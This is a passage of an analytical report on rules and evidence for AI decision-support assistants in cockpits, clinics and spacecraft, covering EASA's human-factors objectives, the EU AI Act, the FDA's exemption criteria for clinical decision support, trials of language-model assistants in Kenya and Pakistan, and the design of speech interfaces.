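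HF-07 goes furthest by proposing that the assistant detect poor decision-making by the pilot in a time-critical situation, raise an alert and help. EASA wants the decision judged by the information the pilot had at the time, which is fairer than judging it by the outcome. Signs that time is short could include the phase of flight, the rate at which the pilot is operating the controls, and stress in the pilot's voice. HF-08 adds that the assistant should propose alternatives and support its position. The pilot and the assistant might work out a plan together, or each might prepare one and then compare them.

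The last of the nine, HF-09, allows tasks to move between the pilot and the assistant during the flight. The pilot might give the assistant all radio calls as far as Lisbon, or one checklist item during a busy exchange with a controller. The pilot has to be aware of every change and the assistant has to register it, or a task may end up with neither of them.

Issue 2 contains no trial results for any of these abilities and sets no limit on how often an assistant may wrongly call a decision poor, although one such error could distract the pilot at a critical moment. EASA acknowledges that human-AI teams involve complexity "we are not able to fully comprehend as of today". The nine objectives are best read as a list of things to test. HF-05 and HF-07 also depend on the assistant judging correctly more often than the person it corrects, which is a higher standard than being right most of the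 time.

### Gestures, screens and changing channels

Much of the guidance on interaction concerns speech. Four objectives cover gesture, which for EASA includes eye movements as well as body movements. Gestures should be easy to associate with the commands they trigger (HF-17). For example, pointing a finger up might mean climb and pointing it down might mean descend. The sign for a number should be the same in every command. Designers should not require a gesture from someone whose hands are busy with the throttle, and they need to provide a way to cancel a gesture.

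People also move their hands while they talk, so the system has to disregard gestures that are not commands (HF-18). A pilot who points upwards while describing a cloud must not trigger a climb. The system must recognise what the user intends (HF-19) and acknowledge it (HF-20), for example with a pulsing green light, since red would look like an alert. Gestures vary between cultures, so a design tested with one airline's crews might fail with another's.

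HF-24 and HF-25 cover combining different ways of communicating, such as voice, screen and vibration. The assistant should use voice when the pilot's hands are occupied, and a screen or vibration when the radio is busy. Under HF-25, it would switch automatically based on the pilot's workload, fatigue, stress and personal preference. EASA wants the assistant to propose the change at first and let the pilot refuse.

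Switching messages between speech and screen could help a good deal in a noisy cockpit, but it could also make the assistant less predictable, and CS 25.1302 requires predictable behaviour. A pilot who expects to hear a message may not look for it on a screen, and cannot easily foresee a switch that depends on an estimate of the pilot's stress. A few fixed rules, such as no speech during radio calls, would provide much of the benefit and be far easier to learn.

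### Errors, failures and a missing workload limit

EASA expects AI to bring new kinds of human error. Pilots may follow plausible but wrong output, and EASA thinks this becomes more likely at each step from level 1B to 2B. Pilots may also skip a task because they believe the assistant has done it. They will have more prompts to approve, and so more chances to press the wrong button.

The design should make such errors less likely (HF-26). Developers can comply using methods familiar from other software, such as studying what users need, keeping layouts and terms consistent, and testing with a broad range of people. HF-27 extends this to teamwork errors. Airlines train crews in crew resource management, the use of all available people, equipment and procedures, and EASA proposes a counterpart for teams that include AI. If an assistant replaces one of two pilots, the new cross-checking procedures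 must be at least as effective as the old ones. This may be one of the hardest requirements in Issue 2 to meet, because a second pilot notices things that no procedure mentions.

Three further objectives deal with errors that still happen. The system should tolerate them (HF-28), give the user opportunities to detect them (HF-29) and inform the user efficiently when it detects one itself (HF-30). For example, the system can read an entry back before acting on it, or flag a missed step, such as a radio frequency change that the pilot should have made on entering busy airspace.

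Under HF-31 to HF-34, a system that fails should diagnose the failure, propose a solution, help carry it out, and tell the user that it keeps logs for later analysis. A pilot would learn what went wrong, which outputs are now unreliable and what to use instead. Like NASA's notice of limits, this works only if the system can detect its own fault. A separate part of Issue 2 offers a better safeguard, an independent monitor that checks the AI's output and switches to a conventional backup when the output is unsafe.

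Workload and customisation are on EASA's list of human-factors (HF) themes, but neither has its own HF objective. Workload comes up indirectly, for instance as a reason to switch from voice to screen. Customisation appears in the guidance on reallocating tasks and on explanation. The HF objectives in Issue 2 set no limit on workload, so an assistant could meet all of them and still leave a pilot busier than before. NASA, by contrast, sets a maximum workload rating on the Bedford scale.

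### The AI Act behind the proposal

EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the EU's AI Act, specifically to its chapter on duties for high-risk AI. Articles 13 and 14 of that chapter matter most for assistants. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output properly, with instructions that cover its capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them.

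These duties apply indirectly to certified aviation products. Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take them into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aircraft, air traffic management and drones. An avionics company would therefore mainly have to comply with EASA's version of Articles 13 and 14, which could resemble the HF objectives.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives EASA more time, but the duties will not apply to cockpit assistants on either date unless the aviation rules change.

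Article 5 of the Act could conflict with HF-07. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes. An assistant that listens for stress in a pilot's voice seems, at first sight, to fall under this ban. Issue 2 came out before the Act was final.

Whether the Act prohibits monitoring pilots for stress depends partly on whether stress counts as an emotion. The Act's recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and they list detecting fatigue in professional pilots as an example of what remains allowed. Stress is partly physical and partly emotional, so a manufacturer could argue either way. The safety exception offers a stronger case, because preventing a crash is clearly a safety purpose. But under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at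 work.

A function that analyses the voice only in an emergency, uses the result only to time an alert, and then deletes it would probably qualify. An airline that stored stress scores and used them to compare its pilots would probably break the law. The European Cockpit Association also wants pilots' data protected from punitive and commercial use, so such a design would meet resistance even if it were lawful. The ban arguably does not cover certified aircraft equipment at all, because Article 2 lists the few provisions that apply to such products and Article 5 is not among them. Relying on that reading without a ruling would be risky.

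EASA offers voice stress as one of several options, so a designer can avoid the problem by using the phase of flight or the rate of control inputs to tell when time is short. Both are easier to measure than voice stress, and a court is unlikely to treat either as an emotion. HF-25 raises the same issue because it calls for the assistant to adapt to stress, and simple rules about when to speak would avoid it there too.

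### Language models are ahead of the rules

The teaming objectives call for an assistant that converses, explains its position and responds to counter-arguments. In 2026 the obvious technology for this is a large language model, but the proposed rules do not yet cover language models. NPA 2025-07 applies to supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. Issue 2 also leaves language models out of scope, though EASA included them in its wider plan. When EASA announced Issue 3, it named reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as additions but did not mention language models.

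Companies are already working on AI assistants while these requirements are still proposals. In August 2025, Lufthansa Group presented a study of a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model at an EASA event. In May 2026, Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI. An Airbus specialist named documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*.

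Another cockpit product, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan reported that it was one of ten finalists, from 50 entries, in a contest EASA held in September 2026. Kairós describes the pilot as the decision-maker and aims to make the software's reasoning traceable. Going by that description, the product resembles Level 1B.

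EASA has good reasons to leave generative AI until later. Its method relies on defining the conditions in which a model will operate and showing that the training data represent them. For a model that detects runways in camera images, this means listing kinds of runway, weather and light. Nobody can make a comparable list for everything a pilot might ask, and users of a general language model cannot inspect the text it was trained on. The cockpit association also worries that an AI system may make up a solution at the edge of its competence without alerting the pilot.

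However, the delay leaves manufacturers with the least guidance for technology that might do what the teaming objectives describe, while the most detailed guidance covers technology that cannot do much of it. Companies could respond by using language models where approval is easier. EASA suggests that AI tools aviation organisations use in their own work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the output. A model that finds the right page of a maintenance manual could meet that condition, since an engineer can read the page. The same model would need a much stronger case for approval in the cockpit, because a pilot in a storm has no time for an independent check.

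The timetable may also slip. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. If he is right, the first products to come under these rules will be Level 1B advisers, and the objectives on explanation will matter sooner than those on teaming.

### Three assistants under a regulator's eye

SafeTeam, an EU-funded research project, asked aviation authorities to review three assistants while developers were still building them. The UK authority examined one for air traffic controllers and one for pilots, and the Spanish authority examined one for drone operators. The results are in the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025).

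The pilots' assistant predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway at the wrong speed, height or configuration. Its developers trained it only for the Airbus A320, using flight data from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus. It displays a text warning but doesn't advise pilots how to respond. Pilots in early focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it. The reviewers concluded that the assistant would be nice to have but would not affect pilots' initial decisions. No HF objective covers whether pilots need an assistant, so one like this might satisfy every rule on legibility and still be hardly worth installing.

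The controllers' assistant forecasts how complex the traffic will become. At the time of the review, it did not show how uncertain its forecasts were and could not detect a gradual decline in their accuracy. National authorities also had no dedicated approval route for a forecasting tool that only advises. A controller who acted on a bad forecast would remain responsible, though the project had not settled how the developer might share that responsibility.

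The assistant draws maps of collision risk for drone operators, based on past air traffic. Areas without receivers are blue, meaning the risk is unknown. The Spanish reviewers worried that operators would assume these areas had no aircraft, a simple form of automation bias. A clear legend and training would help, but the surest remedy is to stop the software from treating blue areas as safe.

The report concluded that it would be "premature to establish a regulatory position". The reviewers assessed research prototypes, partly through workshops and demonstrations, so their findings are weak evidence about finished products. The findings do suggest that basics, such as displaying uncertainty and solving a problem that users have, need attention before negotiation between human and machine.

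### The American approach and the joint industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles, with no counterpart to EASA's 34 objectives. The agency intends to work within existing aviation processes, introduce AI step by step and rely on industry standards. Like EASA, it distinguishes models that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service.

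The two agencies differ most over teamwork. One FAA principle is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool for which people are responsible. EASA avoids the word "awareness" for software but still plans for AI "teammates" that argue and negotiate. The FAA's language is less likely to make pilots overestimate what the software can do, while EASA's usefully forces designers to specify who does what and how the pilot can refuse the AI's proposals. American applicants have more freedom but know less in advance about what the regulator will ask.

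SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, have been working on a joint standard that could narrow the gap. SAE numbers it ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. It covers how engineers develop and verify products that contain machine learning, and was still in preparation when EASA published Issue 2. EASA expects to draw on it for means of compliance. The standard would help a company show that a model performs as specified, but not that a pilot understands the model's output or knows when to reject it.

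In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approval routes for advanced technology and to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems (Ryan 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The agencies also aim to expand the use of portable electronic devices in the cockpit. Because CS 25.1302 doesn't cover these devices, a language-model assistant could reach pilots on a tablet before either agency has finished its rules for assistants built into the instrument panel.

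## Which rules apply to AI assistants that support medical decisions?

In the United States, medical software can fall outside device law because of how it presents its advice, much as a cockpit assistant can fall outside CS 25.1302 because it runs on a tablet. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell such software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. Software that remains a device must meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include a review before sale and tests with users.

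The statute is binding, but the FDA's interpretation of it is only guidance, so a developer may satisfy the statute in another way. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes the guidance revision of 6 January 2026, which replaced a version from 2022. The FDA issued the current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January with a small correction. In the EU, medical device law covers most software of this kind, and the AI Act may add duties.

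### Four criteria for leaving device law

A software function escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
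3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the data that the software analyses. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. In its examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt from device regulation, but software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings is regulated as a device. Detecting a slow trend in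 frequent measurements is one of the more useful things an assistant could do, but software that does this is nearly always a device.

The third criterion requires that the advice go to a health care professional, meaning anyone licensed, registered or certified to give care by a state or other governing body. This includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. Software that gives the same advice to a patient or family member is a device.

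The fourth criterion affects the interface most. It requires the developer to make it possible for doctors to review the reasons for a suggestion, but nobody has to show that they do. Because the criterion concerns the developer's intent, the product does not become a medical device if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the reasons.

### One answer, or an urgent one

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, including a ranked list, but not software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive. Taken strictly, this would subject an assistant to regulation for giving one answer even when only one is sensible. A developer could avoid regulation by adding two treatments that no doctor would choose, which would clutter the screen without helping anyone.

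The January revision deals with this through enforcement discretion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. For instance, software may recommend a single antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may also present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

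This exception is reasonable for software that applies a published guideline, because a developer can check in advance which cases have one right answer, but this isn't possible for a language model that answers open questions. The exception also assumes that the software is right about the alternatives being improbable. If it is wrong, the doctor sees only one answer, without the alternatives that might prompt them to reconsider.

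The FDA is much stricter about urgent decisions. It does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The correction of 29 January removed a reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion, so urgency now counts mainly under the fourth. Several of the FDA's examples differ in little except the time available:

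| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

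An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device however much evidence it displays. The FDA reasons that automation bias grows when people must act quickly. Its only source for this claim is a 2004 paper from a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, so the medical rule rests partly on aviation research more than 20 years old. The conclusion still seems sound, since a person with no time to check advice depends entirely on the advice being good.

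Under EASA's scheme, by contrast, an assistant that only suggests a diversion stays at Level 1B whether the pilot has an hour or ten seconds to consider it. The FDA's approach better identifies cases where a person has the right to refuse a suggestion but little practical ability to do so.

### What the clinician has to be able to see

The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information to meet the fourth criterion. The first three can go in either the software or its labelling, which includes the instructions for use, but the last has to appear with the recommendation itself.

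| Information | What it includes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, intended professional, intended patients | Software or labelling |
| Inputs | Which data the software needs, how to obtain them, why they matter, how good they must be | Software or labelling |
| Method and validation | In plain language, how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on, how it performed in clinical studies | Software or labelling |
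| This patient | The relevant facts about the patient, and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data | With the output |

In one of the FDA's examples, an assistant lists treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The doctor should be able to see which guideline the list comes from, which of the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment, and whether the record lacks an expected laboratory result. The FDA also wants the most relevant information first and further detail on request, because a screen that shows everything at once is hard to review.

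In another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails even though its advice is not urgent, it offers a list of options, and it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The reason is that it does not disclose which parts of the patient's record it uses or which variables most influenced the result. Doctors also cannot find out how the training cases were distributed across sites, ethnic groups and breast densities, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

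This is fairly detailed compared with CS 25.1302, which has no specific clause on reasons for advice. It is also more specific than NASA's requirement for "explanations, rationales and consequences", because it names missing data and validation results. However, a developer can put the validation results in a manual that a busy clinician may never open.

It is hard to identify the "basis" of a language model's answer, because the model can write a plausible reason that may not be what produced the answer. Citing documents gives the doctor something to check, but when Chanda and colleagues tested a dermatology assistant, physicians rated only 60.6% of the cited sources as supporting the answer. On the questions that three physicians rated, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% when the majority did not.

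Reading the citations therefore helped on average. But physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. An assistant could display everything the FDA recommends and still mislead a doctor who reviews it carefully. The fourth criterion makes bad advice easier to detect, but a developer would need to test the assistant with users to find out how often they do.

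### Testing with users under device law

Medical device law has a well-established method for such tests, called usability engineering. The international standard IEC 62366-1, from 2015 with an amendment in 2020, sets out the process. It is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it, so a manufacturer can cite it in an application. The FDA's own guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), covers similar ground and is not binding either. The two differ in vocabulary more than in substance:

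1. The manufacturer describes who will use the device, for what, and where. A nurse on a noisy ward at night is a different user from a specialist in an office.
2. It identifies the critical tasks. For the FDA, these are tasks that could cause serious harm, including compromised care, if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. The IEC standard works with "hazard-related use scenarios", which describe how a sequence of actions could lead to harm.
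3. It runs formative tests while the design can still change. Users try sketches, prototypes or early versions, and the designers fix what goes wrong and test again.
4. It runs a summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing. Representative users perform the critical tasks with the final design under realistic conditions, without help from the test staff.

A summative test has no general pass mark. The manufacturer investigates each error and near miss, asks the participants what led to it, and decides whether a design change could reduce the remaining risk. If 14 of 15 nurses respond correctly to an alarm and one silences it by mistake, the manufacturer still has to explain that error. NASA's limits of 5% and 10% are easier to apply, but a programme could meet them without anyone finding out why participants failed.

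IEC 62366-1 does not set a number of participants for formative or summative tests. Manufacturers commonly use five to eight people from each user group per round of formative testing. For the summative test, the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group, so a test of an assistant for both doctors and nurses would need at least 30.

The FDA's figure draws on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use a web-based time sheet and then drew random groups from them. Groups of five found about 85% of the usability problems on average, but one group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. The time sheet had a fixed set of screens, so every user was exposed to the same problems, but an assistant that writes a new answer each time could have faults that do not appear in any of the 15 sessions.

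IEC 62366-1 has the same weakness as NASA's error count, because it does not treat a device malfunction as a use error. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug on an assistant's advice, the usability team may leave the mistake to the team that measures the model's accuracy. Neither team would then study whether doctors notice wrong recommendations. The FDA's definition of a critical task is broad enough to cover this, because failing to reject a dangerous recommendation could cause serious harm. A manufacturer would need to list "reject wrong advice" as a critical task and include wrong advice in the usability test.

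Software that meets the four criteria avoids the whole process. The FDA notes only that developers of such software may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether it meets the fourth criterion.

### Coloured alerts in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence on a language-model assistant in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, reviews what a clinical officer types into the patient's electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda designed the tool and what happened when half of its clinicians received it.

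In the first version, a clinician had to click a button to get advice, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background. Whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- **Green** means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
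- **Yellow** means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open it.
- **Red** means a safety-critical issue. A pop-up blocks further work until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

Several of these features came from trying the tool with clinicians, as formative testing is meant to work. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda considered checking the record only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. At one point, acknowledging a red alert set off a check of the next, half-written section, which produced another red alert. After too many pop-ups, Penda made the tool more lenient about incomplete histories, but missing vital signs still triggered a red alert.

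The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to have the tool. For the other half, the system ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most treatment errors still occurred when clinicians had the tool.

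The benefit depended on coaching and feedback as well as the software. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could easily be due to chance, so a one-month trial might have shown almost no benefit. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as the group that could not see the alerts. Penda then sped up the system, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

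During that first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the system had generated several red alerts. The alert pop-ups did not appear reliably at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

The green tick deserves more suspicion than it seems to have received. The colours tracked quality, but raters still found treatment errors in 34% of visits whose last treatment check was green, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. A clinician who reads the tick as approval may miss an error because the tool didn't flag it, which is the error of omission described in automation bias. A neutral message such as "check complete" would also end the wait, without suggesting that the plan is right.

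The study had other weaknesses. OpenAI funded it, and employees of OpenAI and Penda did much of the analysis. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. The raters judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Patients did not clearly benefit. In the AI group, 3.8% reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

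A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes directly. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

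Experts again preferred the notes from clinicians who had the tool. Their notes had about 70% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or an appropriate treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, puts this result first in its title. The finding is real but mostly about documentation, and the better notes did not lead to measurably healthier patients within two weeks.

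The trial's most useful result for designers is that clinicians at Penda disregarded good advice far more often than they were misled by bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these must have involved good advice, because only 82 alerts were not rated definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial used no incentives to encourage clinicians.

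A mandatory pop-up evidently ensures little more than that the clinician clicks on it. A designer could ask clinicians for a short reason when they override a red alert, which would make them slower to dismiss it and show the developers which alerts people find wrong. This would also add work to each visit, so it makes sense only for the few alerts where ignoring good advice is dangerous.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

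A randomised trial in Pakistan tested the opposite failure. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

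Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong answer, because the advice was sound in three of the flawed group's six cases. If those three cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. It would be larger among the physicians who read the bad advice.

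The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether these physicians would have done better on their own. In practice, users would also soon abandon an assistant that is wrong half the time. The trial does show that training and freedom to ignore the advice were not enough protection. This is relevant to the FDA's fourth criterion, which is based on the assumption that a professional who can review the advice will exercise independent judgment.

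One possible remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. AI Consult works roughly like this, since it comments on what the clinician has already entered. Answering first is unlikely to be enough, though, because the physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues did so and still gave up some correct answers when the assistant was wrong.

It is hard to recommend simply more trust or less, because stronger prompting would have helped in Nairobi, where the advice was usually good, but would have made matters worse in the Pakistani trial. A summative test therefore needs both good and bad advice, and 15 ordinary sessions are unlikely to include the bad advice by chance. Experts rated 11 of the 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan trial as plainly unsafe. If 15 participants each saw one alert from the same system, the chance that any of them would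 see an unsafe one is about 15%. Testers have to plant unsafe alerts and mix them with enough good ones that participants don't learn to reject everything.

### A medical assistant for astronauts

NASA and Google have developed a proof of concept called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA). A crew medical officer is the astronaut responsible for the crew's medical care and need not be a doctor. Google Cloud describes the assistant as a clinical decision support system for long missions where no physician is aboard or contact with Earth is limited. According to Space.com's *NASA and Google test AI medical assistant for astronaut missions*, it is meant to help the crew diagnose and treat symptoms on their own, and its developers trained it on spaceflight literature.

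*Google and NASA Test AI Medical Assistant for Deep Space Missions* reports that the developers scored the assistant with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination. Medical schools use this examination to test students in a series of staged consultations, which examiners grade on set criteria. Three physicians, one of them also an astronaut, graded the assistant on three scenarios. They put its diagnostic accuracy at 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. CIO Tech Outlook's *NASA, Google Build AI Medical Assistant for Deep-Space Missions* also gives the 88% figure.

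Three scenarios are too few to support a general claim about accuracy. The scores also measure only the assistant's performance, not whether an astronaut with limited medical training would describe the symptoms properly, carry out the examination correctly or notice a wrong diagnosis. Flank pain had the lowest score and is arguably the most worrying scenario, because it can come from a strained muscle or from a kidney stone, a known concern in spaceflight.

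NASA, working with Google, Microsoft and the health software company Ejenta, has since connected the assistant to a handheld ultrasound device during a simulated mission. This brings the assistant closer to what a crew would need, but also makes it less likely to qualify for the FDA's exemption.

No rule was written for an assistant like this on a spacecraft. If a company sold it on Earth, it would probably be a medical device. Analysing ultrasound images would fail the first criterion. A crew medical officer without a medical licence or certificate would not be a health care professional under the third criterion, and in some emergencies the officer might also be the patient. Use in an emergency would fail the fourth criterion. Even for less urgent decisions, the FDA's examples assume a professional with "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence, and a geologist who has taken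 a short medical course may have the time but not the training.

It is less clear whether device law would apply to a tool that NASA used only for its own crew. It might apply to a product that Google supplied, but the answer is less certain for software that NASA built and kept in-house. The FDA's requirements also cover a single product in ordinary medical use and don't cover how it fits into a spacecraft's alarms, displays and procedures.

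NASA-STD-3001 would apply to the mission in any case, through the programme's own requirements. Its clauses on decision aids would cover the assistant, and its limits on workload and user error would apply to the astronaut and the assistant working together. The examination scores do not measure this joint performance. The standard does not set a minimum diagnostic accuracy for the assistant.

NASA could fill much of the gap by voluntarily adopting the medical device process. It would treat crew medical officers as a distinct user group and test them on critical tasks such as scanning a kidney, choosing a drug dose and rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Finding 15 representative users would be difficult, because NASA has only a few dozen active astronauts. Pilots, engineers and scientists with the same short medical training would be reasonable substitutes. They would probably be better than physicians,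 who know too much to show where the assistant's instructions fail.

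## How should an assistant speak, listen and stay silent?

An astronaut holding an ultrasound probe against a crewmate's side has no free hand for a keyboard, so speech is an obvious way to work with a medical assistant. Pilots and spacewalkers often have their hands full too. But speech brings its own errors, because noise can hide a word and a spoken sentence doesn't stay in view like text on a display. The most detailed proposals for handling these errors are ten objectives in EASA's Issue 2 of March 2024 (HF-10 to HF-16 and HF-21 to HF-23), none of which is binding. NASA's guidance on voice control is engineering advice, and much of its flight evidence comes from two Space Shuttle missions.

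### Natural speech or a fixed vocabulary

Spoken procedural language limits both vocabulary and word order. A pilot who might ask in natural speech, "Can we get under this cloud before Lisbon?" would instead say something like "Request altitude one one thousand or below." EASA describes such a message as having a parameter (altitude), a value (one one thousand), sometimes a qualifier (or below), and a set way for the listener to acknowledge it.

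Natural speech requires no special syntax, and either side can ask for clarification. EASA thinks it can also build trust, provided the answers are relevant, unambiguous and timely. But it leaves more room for misinterpretation, which can add to workload and frustrate the user, especially if no other interface offers the same information.

A fixed vocabulary reduces errors, partly because a listener who expects a number after "altitude" will notice if it is missing. However, users have to remember the commands, their order and the permitted qualifiers, and they can't easily express anything the designers didn't foresee. Remembering the commands is probably easy for airline pilots, who use radio phrases every day, but it would be much harder for an astronaut who last practised a command eight months ago.

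Under HF-16, a procedural language should be easy to learn and apply, but EASA proposes no way to test this. Designers could involve the crew in choosing the words. Salazar's *Development Considerations for Implementing a Voice-Controlled Spacecraft System* reports that the crew of the Shuttle mission STS-78 changed some of the commands for a voice-controlled camera system to make them easier to remember. NASA's rule on standard names would also require the chosen words to match those on the panels and in the procedures.

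An assistant can accept both free-form speech and fixed commands. For example, it could let crew members ask in their own words why carbon dioxide is rising, but require a fixed phrase to shut down a scrubber. Requiring fixed phrases only where a mistake would affect the vehicle keeps the list of commands short enough to remember.

### Acknowledging, detecting and repairing

Under HF-10, an assistant that uses natural speech should process the end user's requests, responses and reactions, and acknowledge the user's intention. It has to detect speech, recognise that the speaker wants something from it, work out what that is and act. EASA also wants users to be able to tell easily when the assistant has misunderstood them. A reply such as "Setting seven thousand" gives the pilot a chance to object, whereas a beep or "okay" only confirms that the assistant registered something.

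EASA distinguishes misunderstanding from misinterpretation. In a misunderstanding, the listener doesn't recover the literal message, for example by hearing "seven" when the assistant said "eleven". In a misinterpretation, the listener wrongly fills in something the speaker left out. If the assistant says "The level below is clear", a pilot might hear every word and take it as permission to descend, when the assistant was only reporting that no other aircraft was there.

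The assistant should notify users who may have misunderstood it (HF-11) and recognise a possible misinterpretation from what they say or do (HF-12). EASA suggests several cues:

- a reply or control input that does not fit the message
- the same request several times in a short period
- a correction soon after an action.

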